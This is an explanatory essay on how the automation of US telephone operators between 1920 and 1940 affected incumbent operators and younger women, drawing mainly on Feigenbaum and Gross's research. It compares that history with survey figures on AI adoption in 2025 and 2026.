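# What Telephone Operator Automation Predicts About Job Displacement From General AI

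## What happened to telephone operators, and why are they cited about AI?

Telephone operators connected calls by hand before callers could dial for themselves. In the United States this became one of the most common jobs for young women, but between about 1920 and 1940 machines took over most of the work of connecting local calls, one city at a time. By 1940 just over half of the urban population lived in cities with dial service. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, the economists Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) combined census records, telephone company archives and thousands of local newspaper articles to find out what happened to the operators and to the young women who might otherwise have become operators. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) and employment now often cite the case because few technologies have taken over so much of a major occupation so abruptly.

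### The switchboard, the dial and the cutover

Each telephone line ran to a switchboard in a nearby building, the exchange, which typically served up to 10,000 subscribers. When a subscriber picked up the telephone, an operator answered, asked for the number, and joined the two lines by plugging a wire into the right jack. A call to someone on another exchange travelled over a trunk line and could pass through a second operator.

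In the early decades, operators did more than connect calls. According to *Goodbye, Operator* (Price, 2019), an operator then looked after 50 to 100 customers, knew them by name, took messages, made wake-up calls, and sent for the police or a doctor when needed. In big cities, speed came to matter more. Operators there handled several hundred calls an hour at peak times, and needed months of practice to clear old connections while watching for the lights that signalled new ones.

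The dial telephone let callers make connections without an operator. Turning the dial sent electrical pulses down the line, which drove a series of selectors at the exchange until they completed a circuit to the right telephone. An automatic exchange opened in La Porte, Indiana, in 1892. The Bell System, the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) group that ran most US telephones, began to adopt the technology only in 1919 and did not finish until 1978.

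In any one place, though, the change was quick. A telephone company spent two or three years getting regulatory approval, installing equipment, handing out dial telephones and printing new directories. At the cutover, engineers took a few minutes to cut the wires from the manual switchboards and connect them to the machines. Cities of under 100,000 people usually changed all at once, and larger ones exchange by exchange. Similar towns could change many years apart. Lawrence, Massachusetts, had its cutover in December 1924, while Lowell, ten miles away, kept its manual switchboards until March 1939.

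Dial equipment handled only local calls. Companies still needed operators for long-distance calls, information and emergencies, and they preferred older, more experienced women for this work. Even so, AT&T projected in the 1910s that the number of operators in large cities would fall by up to 80%. This was about right for young women. Feigenbaum and Gross found that the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators in a city fell by 50% to 80% after its first cutover to dial.

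### Who the operators were

Telephone companies first hired men and boys as operators, then turned to young women, who cost less and whom managers considered faster, more polite and more patient. By 1910 almost all operators were women, and roughly nine in ten were white, American-born women. AT&T hired no Black operators until after 1940. According to a 1946 government report, the companies wanted high-school graduates aged 18 or slightly older who lived with their families, had good eyesight and hearing, wrote legibly, did arithmetic quickly and stayed calm with irritable customers. Apart from the minimum age, most of these requirements seem to have applied in earlier decades too.

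In 1920, operators made up about 2% of all working women in the United States and about 4% of young, white, American-born ones. In the Western states, the share approached 7% among those aged 16 to 20. AT&T was by then the country's largest employer, and operators were about half of its staff.

The job was a good one compared with the other work these women could get. Feigenbaum and Gross class it as middle-skill work based on where its pay ranked among young women's wages, and former operators described it as better paid and more interesting than factory work. Price is less positive about the pay, but lists the libraries, athletic clubs, free lunches and disability plans that companies used to try to attract women from middle-class homes. Still, the pace wore people out. Turnover was as high as 40% a year, according to internal AT&T memos.

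Because turnover was that high, many more women worked as operators over time than held the job at any one moment. A company with 100 operators had to hire 40 more every year to maintain its staff, so about 400 additional women might work there over a decade. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that 13.7% of white, American-born women born around 1900 worked as operators at some point between 1910 and 1940.

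Displacement is the loss of a job, or of openings for it, because a machine takes over its tasks. A city's cutover could displace women in either way. Incumbent operators, the women recorded as operators in the census before the cutover, could lose the job they had. Later cohorts, the young women who reached working age after the cutover, lost openings that older women had been able to take.

Operators became an older group as entry-level jobs disappeared. In 1920 young, white, American-born women held 68% of operator jobs at telephone companies, and by 1940 they held 28%. Over the same period the share of operators who were married rose from 12% to 40%, so the job had evidently become a career for some women.

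### How many operators there were

Two counts of telephone operators disagree. Feigenbaum and Gross used individual census returns for people aged 16 and over, and counted operators in the telephone industry separately from those on private switchboards in places such as offices, hotels and hospitals. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Major Occupation Group of the Experienced Civilian Labor Force, by Sex* and the detailed occupation tables printed with it start at age 14 and count all operators together.

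| Census year | Telephone industry, Feigenbaum and Gross | Other industries, Feigenbaum and Gross | All operators, U.S. Census Bureau |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 73,000 | 2,400 | 98,000 |
| 1920 | 135,000 | 5,700 | 190,000 |
| 1930 | 182,000 | 22,800 | 249,000 |
| 1940 | 153,000 | 41,200 | 214,000 |
| 1950 | | | 375,000 |
| 1960 | | | 372,000 |
| 1970 | | | 420,000 |

The lower age limit explains some of the gap between the counts, though probably not all of it. Both counts rise to 1930 and fall by 1940.

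The fall reversed in the 1940s, when the Bureau's total rose by three-quarters, although 60% of Bell telephones already had dials when that decade began. Price attributes the growth to rising demand for telephone service. The number of operators at telephone companies peaked around 1950, but the size of that peak is uncertain. Price reports a fall from about 342,000 at mid-century to under 250,000 in 1960. Yet *Women's Employment by Occupations and Industries*, an American handbook from the mid-1960s, gives about 342,000 women operators in both the 1950 and the 1960 census. Price's earlier figure therefore seems to cover every employer, and his later figure only telephone companies. Employment eventually collapsed. About 40,000 operators remained in 1984, and telecommunications companies employed 1,460 by 2019.

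These totals are a poor guide to displacement. The country had more operators in 1950 than before the Bell System installed its first dial, even though most of the jobs for young women at the local exchange had disappeared in one city after another.

Some sources give a much larger figure. The economics blog Conversable Economist counts 342,000 operators at the Bell System and some independent companies in 1950, plus "another 1 million or so" at private switchboards, and concludes that about one in 13 working women was an operator. The SPARK Museum also gives the 1 million figure.

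The census contradicts the million figure. The U.S. Census Bureau counted 375,000 operators of every kind in 1950, of whom 342,000 were women, or about one in 48 of the roughly 16.4 million women in the labour force. For the higher figure to be right, private switchboards, which employed 41,000 people in 1940, would have had to grow more than twentyfold in ten years. Other figures from the period fit the census. The Telecommunications History Group's *Operator Photographs* gives a total of more than 250,000 women operators in telephone service and businesses in 1946, and History News Network's *A Reunion of Maine Switchboard Operators Recalls Old Era of Telecommunications* puts the Bell System's own operators in the 1950s at more than 220,000. Perhaps the million included receptionists and clerks who worked a small switchboard among other duties. The error makes the reassuring reading of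 the case look stronger, because it implies that the economy found new work for more than three times as many operators as the census recorded.

### What people writing about AI take from the case

In *AI lessons from the telephone operators of the 1920s*, a Marketplace radio interview from August 2023, the Vox journalist Dylan Matthews said that women who were operators when the machines arrived "really did suffer", while women a few years younger mostly did not. Matthews also said that, given enough time, the economy and people in general are "quite resilient".

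A March 2026 column on the news site Semafor used telephone operators to argue that AI will displace workers slowly. Phone companies took at least six decades after the invention of automatic switching to phase out operators, the columnist reasoned, so people of working age today will mostly keep their jobs and the disruption will fall on their children. But six decades is how long the whole network took. An operator in Lawrence in 1924 did not have that long, and her experience is closer to what a worker wants to know about. The column also quoted the economist Anton Korinek, who disagreed and was "super worried" about major American job losses as soon as that year.

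By October 2026, the same history was being cited as a warning about AI. *Kvinnodominerande yrken kan förlora fler jobb till AI* (Stenlund, 2026), a Swedish report on a CNBC article, gave operators and the secretaries and typists of the 1980s as examples of women's occupations in which new technology had eliminated many jobs. It also cited an International Labour Organization estimate that almost one in ten women in high-income countries works in an occupation at especially high risk from AI. Citing Feigenbaum and Gross, it reported that many working operators lost their jobs and had to take worse-paid ones or leave the labour market, while younger women adapted.

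### Three claims inside "work simply changes"

The most common use of the case is the optimistic one. As Conversable Economist described it in August 2024, people bring up the operators to show that when hundreds of thousands of jobs disappear, "workers do manage to transition to new jobs". Applied to AI, this becomes the view that AI will only change work. That view runs together three claims:

1. Total employment does not fall.
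2. The people displaced find comparable work.
3. The same will hold for AI.

Total employment can recover while displaced workers remain worse off, because the total measures how many jobs are filled, regardless of who fills them. Suppose a town has 1,000 working women, 20 of them operators, and a cutover ends 15 of the operators' jobs. Over the next ten years, new offices and restaurants create 15 jobs. Ten of the displaced operators take jobs there, five of them at lower pay. The other five displaced operators stop working, and school leavers fill the remaining jobs. The town again has 1,000 working women, but ten of the 15 who lost their jobs are out of work or earning less.

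The numbers are invented, but the pattern resembles what Feigenbaum and Gross report. After cutovers, later cohorts of young women were as likely to have a job as before, but existing operators were more likely to be out of work or in a lower-paying occupation a decade later. Such losses would barely show in national totals, because the female labour force grew by about 2.1 million between 1920 and 1930, more than fifteen times the number of operators in the telephone industry in 1920.

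The second claim is harder to test than the first because many young women at the time left paid work when they married or had children. A former operator who was at home in 1930 had not necessarily lost her job to automation. A fair test has to follow individual women from one census to the next and compare them with similar women in cities that still had manual switchboards.

Even if the first two claims are true of the operators, the third remains open. Feigenbaum and Gross believe their findings are general. They note that dial service threatened about as large a share of working women as the share of American workers who are now cashiers or customer service staff, and that operators lost their jobs more abruptly than most people at risk today are likely to. But they concede that dial directly affected a small part of total employment compared with software, robots or AI. Dial also did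 only one task. Young women who could no longer become operators found work as typists, secretaries and waitresses, jobs that a telephone exchange could not do. General AI, meaning AI able to do most of the tasks people are paid for, might be able to do many of the replacement jobs as well.

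## Why did automation take the Bell System about sixty years?

The prediction that AI will displace workers slowly is based on how long the telephone network took to automate, so whether it holds depends on what delayed the telephone companies. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) investigated the delay in a companion study, *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, using AT&T's archives, newspaper reports and census records. AT&T was very large, made its own equipment and could easily raise money, so the usual reasons for delay don't seem to apply.

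### From the first machine to the last switchboard

Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented automatic switching in 1889, allegedly because the local operator, a competitor's wife, was redirecting his calls. Small companies outside the Bell System were the first to buy it, often for rural exchanges where a night operator would have had little to do.

AT&T began its own trials in 1902. The early machines didn't save much money or give better service than operators, and AT&T's engineers kept testing for another fifteen years. By 1917 the machines could match operators in speed and accuracy. The engineers then recommended them for large cities with several exchanges and advised keeping operators in smaller cities. Each regional Bell company decided when to convert.

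The first Bell dial telephones went into service in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. Dial telephones made up 32% of the Bell total by 1930 and 60% by 1940. The last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island off California, closed in June 1978. The conversion took almost sixty years from the Norfolk installation and almost ninety from Strowger's invention.

According to AT&T's records, for most of the first three decades after the automatic switch was invented, the company's engineers did not think it was good enough. This contradicts the Semafor column, which treated the switch as fully able to do the operator's job from the start.

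### Why manual switching became more expensive

A network with N subscribers has N(N−1)/2 possible connections, which is about half a million for 1,000 subscribers and just over a billion for 45,000. As a result, the work of connecting calls grew faster than the number of customers. Operators in big cities had to reach more switchboard positions, learn more exchange names and pass more calls through colleagues at other exchanges.

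AT&T feared that it would run out of operators. In a 1930 internal memo, it warned that if growth continued, it would soon need most of the young women it considered suitable. Managers also blamed competition from other employers for pushing up operators' wages. Feigenbaum and Gross found little support for that, because cities where more young women had jobs were no more likely to convert early. This suggests that the shortage came from AT&T's own growth.

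The rising cost was probably a big-city problem. Across the US telephone industry, employees per million calls fell from 15.5 in 1902 to 12.0 in 1917, before the Bell System had converted any exchange. Most of the evidence for rising costs comes from AT&T's own engineers, who were comparing methods for large cities.

### What had to change along with the switch

AT&T had built its whole business around operators, so replacing them meant changing much else:

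- **Numbering.** Callers used to give the operator the name of an exchange and a four-digit number, and a dial could not transmit a name. AT&T's solution was to print letters next to the digits, so that callers could dial the first letters of the exchange's name.
- **Billing.** Operators timed calls and wrote the tickets from which the company prepared bills. Other staff had to take over this work.
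- **Pricing.** Operators' wages rose and fell with the number of calls, while machines were a large cost paid in advance. Telephone companies needed regulators' permission to change their rates, and often asked for an increase when they converted.
- **Equipment.** Every customer needed a new telephone and a new directory, and some exchanges needed a new building. While a city was partly converted, engineers also needed switchboards that could link manual and dial exchanges.

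Companies also had to teach the public to dial through newspapers, radio, film previews and demonstrations. Some customers resented doing work that operators had done for them.

Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to show why such links can block automation. A firm has several activities, such as billing and maintenance, and one task, connecting calls, that is part of all of them. Suppose each activity would cost 1.00 per unit of output with no savings at all. Automating call connection saves 0.10, and automating the activity's own task saves another 0.10. Using the same type of technology for both, whether manual or automatic, saves 0.15 because they work well together. These numbers are invented, but they follow the model:

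| What the firm automates | Cost of each activity |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.85 |
| Call connection only | 0.90 |
| Everything | 0.65 |

In the model, automating call connection alone makes the firm worse off, even if the machine is free. Automating every activity cuts costs by almost a quarter, but the firm must pay to change them all at once, which is worthwhile only in a large market. Feigenbaum and Gross did not estimate the real savings, so the model shows how the obstacle could work but not how large it was.

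Feigenbaum and Gross's statistical evidence is about staffing. They studied 2,846 cities of up to 100,000 people using difference-in-differences, a method that compares changes over time in places affected by an event with changes in unaffected places. After a cutover, as the number of operators fell sharply, telephone companies employed roughly 10% more female clerks, 14% more electrical engineers, 9% more managers and 10% fewer electricians than they otherwise would have. Most of these cities had only a few such workers to begin with, so the percentages represent few jobs. The results confirm that companies reorganised when they converted, but they cannot show that the need to reorganise caused the delay. For that, Feigenbaum and Gross rely on the archives.

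Another possible cause is that AT&T was a regulated monopoly with little reason to automate quickly. Feigenbaum and Gross answer that regulators let the company earn a return on its investment, which gave it a reason to buy machines. They also note that conversion lasted from 1912 to 1976 in Britain and from 1912 to 1991 in Australia, under different regulations. But state-owned postal services ran the telephones in both countries, so those telephone services had little competition either. Feigenbaum and Gross say they cannot determine how competition would have changed the pace.

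### Why large cities went first

Once the machines worked, a city's size largely determined when it converted. If the cost of connecting calls by hand grows with the square of the number of subscribers, so does the saving from a machine that makes each connection cheaper, and a city with ten times as many subscribers saves a hundred times as much. The real relationship was surely less exact, but larger cities did convert earlier. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in the sample had at least one dial exchange, compared with 79% of the next 50, 31% of those ranked 101 to 500, and 7% of the rest.

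Small places had to wait until the equipment improved or their populations grew. There were many such places because 43.5% of Americans still lived in rural areas in 1940. Santa Catalina Island had only about 2,000 residents when its telephone service was automated.

The Depression and the Second World War added to the delay. Telephone companies planned few new cutovers during the Depression, so dial spread more slowly in the late 1930s. During the war the government restricted the use of scarce copper, and new installations almost stopped. Feigenbaum and Gross judge that both interruptions were too short to explain a lag of decades.

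### Decades for the country, minutes for an exchange

The national figures combine thousands of separate conversions spread over many years. Each conversion ended in a cutover that took minutes, usually at midnight on a Saturday, when few people were calling.

The difference between the two speeds explains how the number of operators in the telephone industry could rise by more than a third during the 1920s while most young operators' jobs disappeared in each converted city. The network was growing faster than the companies could convert it. The United States had 11.7 million telephones in 1917 and 18.5 million in 1927. Even if a third of the 1927 telephones had been on dial, the other 12.3 million would have outnumbered all the telephones in 1917. Manual exchanges in unconverted cities therefore kept hiring, and converted cities still needed some operators for long-distance and other calls.

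In the 1930s, the number of operators in the industry fell because growth in calls no longer made up for the jobs lost to dial. Americans made only 6% more calls in 1937 than in 1927, while the share of Bell telephones on dial almost doubled between 1930 and 1940.

National totals of operators kept misleading people who knew the industry well. A 1964 book quoted by Conversable Economist reports that an AT&T executive vice-president expected the company to need about as many operators as before, or perhaps more, even once nearly every telephone had a dial. The census count rose during the 1960s, but the job later almost disappeared.

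### Will AI spread slowly too?

The best argument that AI will also spread slowly is that firms have to reorganise first. Feigenbaum and Gross expect AI to spread quickly where it fits into an existing process, as in detecting card fraud, and slowly where the surrounding work must be redesigned, as in health care or drug discovery. They compare this with the US tax authority's move to computers in the 1960s, which required new taxpayer numbers and shifted work from local branches to central offices. *To understand AI adoption focus on the interdependencies*, an article from the American think tank AEI, makes the same argument, using telephone switchboards as its example.

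However, several causes of the delay in dial matter much less for AI. The Bell System had to put equipment into every exchange and a new telephone into every home, and one manufacturer, AT&T's own subsidiary Western Electric, made all of it. AI does need chips, electricity and data centres, but a single data centre can serve firms anywhere, and they can start using it at the same time. A small firm can also buy just a few subscriptions, whereas a small town had to pay for a whole exchange.

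Official US figures show AI use rising quickly. Since September 2023 the Census Bureau has regularly asked businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. At first it asked only about producing goods or services, and the share answering yes rose from 3.7% to about 10% by late 2025, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026). In November 2025 the Bureau widened the question to any business function. Under that wording, the share rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a regularly updated analysis by the health-care data consultancy Kent Applied. That is about seven percentage points in less than eleven months, while dial gained about three points a year between 1919 and 1940.

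Willison (2026) reports in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that an executive order has since led the Bureau to change the question again, replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The share was 25.0% by November 1, but the new wording makes comparisons with earlier figures less certain.

Other measures give higher figures because they count different things. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) cites an index based on payments by more than 85,000 businesses that use Ramp, a corporate spending platform. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares the Census survey with surveys of workers and executives. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, gives more weight to firms with more employees.

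| What the measure counts | Date | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms that used AI in the past two weeks | October 2026 | 24.6% | Kent Applied |
| The same question, weighted by employment | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| US workers who use generative AI at work | November 2025 | 41% | Allen |
| Ramp businesses that paid for AI that month | September 2026 | 55.9% | Benaich |
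| US workers whose firm uses AI, according to executives | November 2025 | 78% | Allen |

Much of the gap comes from large firms, which use AI more. Firms with at least 250 employees make up less than 1% of US firms but employ 56% of workers, so a survey that counts every firm equally gives them little weight. Ramp's customers are not a representative sample of US firms, and its index leaves out free AI tools and AI built into other software, as the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) points out.

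Larger firms are ahead with AI, just as larger cities were with dial, but the gap is far smaller. Willison calculates that by early October 2026, 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI, compared with 23.3% of firms with one to four. Firms with five to nine employees had the lowest rate, at 21.1%. This suggests that upfront costs, which kept dial out of small towns for decades, are not much of a barrier to AI. Differences between industries are larger. In May 2026, 39.7% of firms in the information sector used AI, compared with around 14% of retailers, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

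But these figures overstate how far AI has spread compared with dial. A cutover moved almost all of a city's local calls to machines overnight, whereas a firm counts as using AI even if a few employees used it briefly. In the worker survey that Allen cites, only 12% of workers had used generative AI at work every day of the previous week. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, who used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years.

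So firms have started using AI much faster than telephone companies installed dial, but most had not yet reorganised their work around it when these surveys were done. Reorganisation could still take years, as it did at AT&T, or it could go faster, because many firms are attempting it at once and can copy each other's successful methods. A closer equivalent to the dial figures would be the share of a particular task, such as answering customers' calls, that firms have handed over to AI completely, but none of the figures above measures that.

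## What happened to working operators when their city changed to dial?

The slow pace of the national conversion did not protect operators whose own exchange was next. Feigenbaum and Gross followed more than 27,000 operators over the ten years from one census to the next. Operators whose city converted during that time were about 8 percentage points less likely to still be telephone operators than those in cities that had not, and about 4 points less likely to be working at all. Those who still worked were more often in lower-paid occupations.

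These effects may look small given that dial automated most of the local operators' work, partly because about three-quarters of operators left the job within ten years even in cities that did not switch to dial. The averages also include women who had resigned before the cutover and so could not lose their jobs to it. Women still working as operators on the day of the cutover probably fared a good deal worse than these averages.

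### Finding women who had changed their names

A linked sample is a set of people whom researchers have found in two successive censuses, so that they can compare each person's circumstances at both dates. Linking men is fairly routine. Researchers search the second census for a man with the same name, birthplace and year of birth as in the first, allowing for spelling mistakes.

This fails for most young women of the period because they took a new surname when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross give the example of Daisy Fay, from the novel *The Great Gatsby*. Suppose the 1920 census lists her as an operator, born in Kentucky in 1902, and she marries Tom Buchanan in 1922. A search of the 1930 census for Daisy Fay will miss her. It may also find a different Daisy from Kentucky who has married a Mr Fay, and the researcher would then wrongly link the two women's records.

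Earlier researchers had ways to deal with women changing their names at marriage, but Feigenbaum and Gross judged that none would work for operators. Some had followed only women who were single in both censuses or married in both. But few operators were already married, and losing her job might affect whether a single operator stayed single. Others had used marriage certificates to connect maiden and married names, but the coverage of those records varies too much between states for a national study.

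Feigenbaum and Gross relied on family historians instead. They worked in four steps:

1. They listed the women aged 16 to 60 whom the census recorded as operators in the telephone industry, in the cities they were studying. These were cities of up to 100,000 people that had not yet converted. The list had 96,183 women for 1920 and 61,110 for 1930.
2. They looked for each woman on FamilySearch, a public genealogy website where users write pages about dead people, usually their own ancestors, and attach historical records to them. They found 34.6% of the 1920 operators and 37.0% of the 1930 operators.
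3. They checked whether a user had also attached the woman's entry in the next census. About half of the women with pages had one.
4. They used the reel, page and line number of each entry to find it in the full census data, which gave the woman's occupation, industry, marital status and children at both dates.

The sample has 16,253 operators linked from 1920 to 1930 and 11,220 linked from 1930 to 1940. When a woman changed her name at marriage, as Daisy Fay did when she became Daisy Buchanan, the link came from a descendant or genealogist who might know about the wedding or have the certificate, rather than from a computer matching records.

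### Who is missing from the linked sample

Multiplying the success rates in the second and third steps gives a final sample of about 17% of the 1920 operators and 18% of the 1930 operators.

That sixth of the women is not a random sample. A woman is more likely to have a page if she has descendants who enjoy genealogy. FamilySearch is also affiliated with the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, so its users are not typical of the country.

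Feigenbaum and Gross corrected for this by giving more weight to women who were less likely to be linked. They estimated each woman's chance of being linked from what the first census recorded about her, including her age, race, marital status, children, state of birth and how common her name was. If, hypothetically, they could link 30% of operators born in Utah and 10% of those born in Georgia, each linked woman from Georgia would count three times as much as each one from Utah.

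Operators in cities with a cutover were no more or less likely to be linked than operators elsewhere, so the unlinked women should not by themselves create a difference between the two groups. Restricting the sample to women who were single in both censuses or married in both, as older methods would have done, gave similar results.

Reweighting can only use what the first census recorded, though, and that census could not record whether a single 20-year-old would later have children. An operator who never married and worked all her life has no grandchildren to put her on a family tree, and such women also had the most to lose from a cutover. If the sample has too few of them, the estimated harm is probably somewhat too low.

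### Comparing operators with their neighbours

Feigenbaum and Gross compared operators in converted cities with operators elsewhere. Because the cities might have differed in other ways, such as a mill closing in one of them, they also compared each operator with working women who lived near her. They searched her census enumeration district, an area of roughly 1,000 residents, for women who had jobs, were within five years of her age, and matched her in race, marital status, whether they had children, and whether they and their parents were American-born. They found matches for about three-quarters of the operators, with an average of 4.7 women each, and traced these women through FamilySearch in the same way.

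The estimated effect of a cutover is the difference between two gaps. In cities that kept manual switchboards, operators were 24.6 percentage points more likely than their matched neighbours to be telephone-company operators ten years later. In cities with a cutover, they were 15.9 points more likely, so the estimated effect is a reduction of 8.7 points. This works like difference-in-differences, except that the first comparison is between operators and their neighbours instead of between two dates. Anything that affected all the working women in a city equally, such as a mill closure, cancels out.

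Feigenbaum and Gross also ran a stricter version that compared each operator only with her own matched neighbours. The two versions gave very similar results for operators of all ages combined.

### Keeping the job, or any job

The table gives the main results for employment, in percentage points, from the first version.

| Situation ten years later | Operators' lead over matched women, no cutover | Effect of a cutover | Operators' lead after a cutover |
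|---|---|---|---|
| Operator in the telephone industry | +24.6 | −8.7 | +15.9 |
| Other job in the telephone industry | +1.9 | +1.0 | +2.9 |
| Operator in another industry | +2.3 | +0.4 | +2.7 |
| Working at all | +2.1 | −4.2 | −2.1 |

Almost none of the operators' neighbours had become operators, so the first row implies that, without a cutover, only about a quarter of operators were still in the job ten years later. A cutover reduced that share by about a third.

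The share of working operators who lost their jobs was smaller than the share of jobs that disappeared. *The Dial Telephone and Unemployment* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 1932) examined staffing at 20 telephone exchanges and companies and estimated that full conversion eliminated about two-thirds of the operator jobs that manual service would have required. Working operators probably lost less because the companies preferred experienced women for the remaining jobs. Much of the loss therefore fell on young women whom the companies never hired (discussed in "What happened to the next generation of young women?").

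The other rows of the table show where the displaced operators went. For every 1,000 operators in a city with a cutover, about 87 fewer were still telephone-company operators ten years later than if there had been no cutover. Of those 87, about 42 were no longer working, ten had another job in the telephone industry, and four were operators in another industry. The remaining 31 or so must have moved into other kinds of work. These figures are rough because each estimate has a margin of error, and the number who became operators in another industry could easily be zero.

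Some operators moved to private switchboards after their city changed to dial, but women in cities without a cutover did too, and cutovers caused few or no additional moves. The common account puts more emphasis on this route. According to ETHW's *Telephone Operators*, an article on an engineering history website, many operators found other work, such as running the switchboards in office buildings.

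The 4.2-point fall in employment is less certain than the fall in operator jobs. Its standard error is 1.2 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 7 points. For comparison, 41% of all the women in the sample, operators and neighbours together, were working ten years later.

Age made a large difference. The next table divides the operators by their age in the first census.

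| Age | Operators' lead in still being operators, no cutover | Effect of a cutover on still being an operator | Effect of a cutover on working at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 to 20 | +17.2 | −5.0 | −4.1 |
| 21 to 25 | +24.6 | −7.4 | −2.6 |
| Over 25 | +39.5 | −13.9 | −6.6 |

Women over 25 were the most likely to have stayed in the job without automation, so they lost the most when their city changed to dial. About half of those displaced stopped working, or closer to 60% in the stricter version of the estimate. Feigenbaum and Gross point out that operating a switchboard was one of the few jobs open to women that could become a career.

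The employment effects for the two younger groups are less reliable. The figure for women aged 21 to 25 could be due to chance in both versions, and the figure for those aged 16 to 20 is clearly different from zero in only one. Most of these women would have left paid work anyway. Ten years later, 35% of the youngest group and their neighbours were working, compared with 57% of the oldest.

### Lower-paid occupations

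The census did not ask about earnings until 1940, so Feigenbaum and Gross estimated pay in earlier years from a woman's occupation. Each woman's occupation score is the 1940 median earnings of all women in her occupation, whatever she herself was paid.

Among operators who were still working, a cutover lowered the score by about 5.5% compared with what it would otherwise have been. Feigenbaum and Gross write that exposed operators' scores fell by 5% while those of their unexposed peers rose by 8%, which is easy to misread as meaning that the exposed women ended up 13% behind.

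Ten years later, operators in cities without a cutover scored 8% higher than their matched neighbours. Among operators who kept working, a cutover lowered scores by 5%, which removed most of that lead. If a matched neighbour scored 100, an operator in a city that kept its manual switchboards scored about 108, and one in a converted city scored about 102. On average, exposed operators who kept working ended up about level with similar women, or slightly ahead.

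Operators aged 21 to 25 lost their whole lead of about 6%, while younger and older operators kept a lead of 4% or 5%.

However, exposed operators were much more likely to have moved to a lower-ranked occupation. Feigenbaum and Gross ranked occupations by score, divided them into ten groups, and counted the women who had dropped to a lower group. About 22% of all working women in the sample had. A cutover raised an operator's chance of dropping by about 10 percentage points, which suggests that roughly a third of exposed operators who were still working had moved down. Their text gives this proportion as roughly 10%, but that counts only the increase caused by the cutover, not the women who would have moved down anyway.

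So an exposed operator could drop to a lower-paid occupation and still be no worse off than her neighbours, because she had started from a better job. The typical displaced operator who kept working did acceptably compared with her neighbours, but she took a loss compared with her own prospects before the cutover. The claim that displaced people find comparable work should be judged by the second comparison.

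The score covers only women who were working. If the women who stopped working could have found only poor jobs, the true loss was larger than 5.5%.

### Marriage and moving away

In the linked sample, a cutover made no clear difference to an operator's chance of marrying, although some newspaper reports made the job losses seem painless by mentioning that operators were leaving to marry. Of all the women in the sample who were single in the first census, 71% had married by the next one. A possible exception is single operators over 25, whose chance of marrying rose by 3 percentage points after a cutover in one version of the analysis and 6 in the other. Only the larger figure is even marginally significant. Cutovers had no clear effect on having children in any age group, and a possible small rise for all ages combined disappeared in the stricter version.

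Marriage therefore cannot explain most of the fall in employment. Many operators would have married whether or not their city switched to dial, but after the switch, those who wanted to keep working had lost their old jobs.

Operators were also more likely to move away after a cutover. Feigenbaum and Gross measured this in several ways, including whether a woman had moved more than 10, 25 or 50 miles and whether she was living in a different city or state. All the measures rose, mainly because of operators who had been over 20 in the first census. The increases were small and some were imprecise, but they are notable because few people at the time expected a woman to have a long career. An operator's skill was worth most to a telephone company, and most cities had only one, so a woman who wanted to keep using her skill might have to move to a city that still had manual switchboards. Because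 family historians had traced the women wherever they went, the sample includes those who moved.

### Women still at the switchboard on cutover day

All these results are averages over women who were operators in the first census, including those who had left the job before their city changed to dial. A woman who resigned in 1921 could not lose her job to a cutover in 1925, but the average counts her as exposed to it. The averages therefore understate the harm to women who were still operators at the cutover.

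The size of the dilution depends on how many operators had left, which the census does not show. If every operator had been equally likely to leave, at the top turnover rate of 40% a year, only 8 in 100 would remain after five years and fewer than 1 in 100 after ten. Yet in cities without a cutover, about 25 in 100 were still operators after ten years. So resignations must have been concentrated among newer operators, while a core of women stayed for years.

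A city might convert to dial halfway between two censuses, five years after the first. If about 25 of every 100 operators would remain after ten years, at least 25 should remain after five, apart from any who leave and come back. If the same share of the remaining operators left each year, 50 would remain after five years. Because newer operators left fastest, the true number is probably between 25 and 50.

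The next table assumes three different shares and divides the average effects by each. The shares are assumptions, not measurements.

| Assumed share still operators at the cutover | Less likely to be an operator at the next census | Less likely to be working at the next census |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 29 points | 14 points |
| 40% | 22 points | 11 points |
| 50% | 17 points | 8 points |

If 40% of the women were still at the switchboard when their city changed to dial, the harm to them would be two and a half times the average. Women over 25 stayed longer. If half of them were still there, the fall in employment for that half would be about 13 points, double the 6.6-point average for their age group.

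The calculation also assumes that a cutover did not affect women who had already left. Some of them may have hoped to return, perhaps once their children were older, and the cutover removed that option. If so, they bore part of the loss, and the figures in the table are too high. But the women still at the switchboard include those whom the company kept for long-distance calls or other work, so the women who lost their jobs must have fared worse than the table suggests.

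The linked sample also leaves out women who became operators after one census and lost the job before the next. Telephone companies needed extra operators, beyond the usual replacements, while they prepared for a cutover to dial. At one exchange that the Bureau of Labor Statistics studied, 74 of the 288 operators in 1925 were still in training, and the exchange switched to dial in about 1927. A woman hired there in 1925 and no longer needed in 1927 would not have been an operator in either the 1920 or the 1930 census, so these results do not include her job loss.

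Dylan Matthews's remark about how working operators suffered is therefore fairer than it looks from the averages, at least for those who were still operators when their city changed to dial.

### What 78 displaced operators were doing a year later

A survey from the period comes closer to the women who actually lost their jobs. Ethel Best, of the Women's Bureau of the US Department of Labor, published a report on the change to dial in 1933. As Feigenbaum and Gross summarise it, the report drew on surveys of displaced operators in two cities, both of which are in their own sample. Of the 78 women in the survey, 51 had jobs a year later:

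- 18 were back with the telephone company, some of them at exchanges in other cities.
- 10 worked in shops.
- 8 had clerical jobs.
- 7 operated private switchboards.
- 4 worked in factories.
- 4 had other jobs, such as waitress, nurse or beautician.

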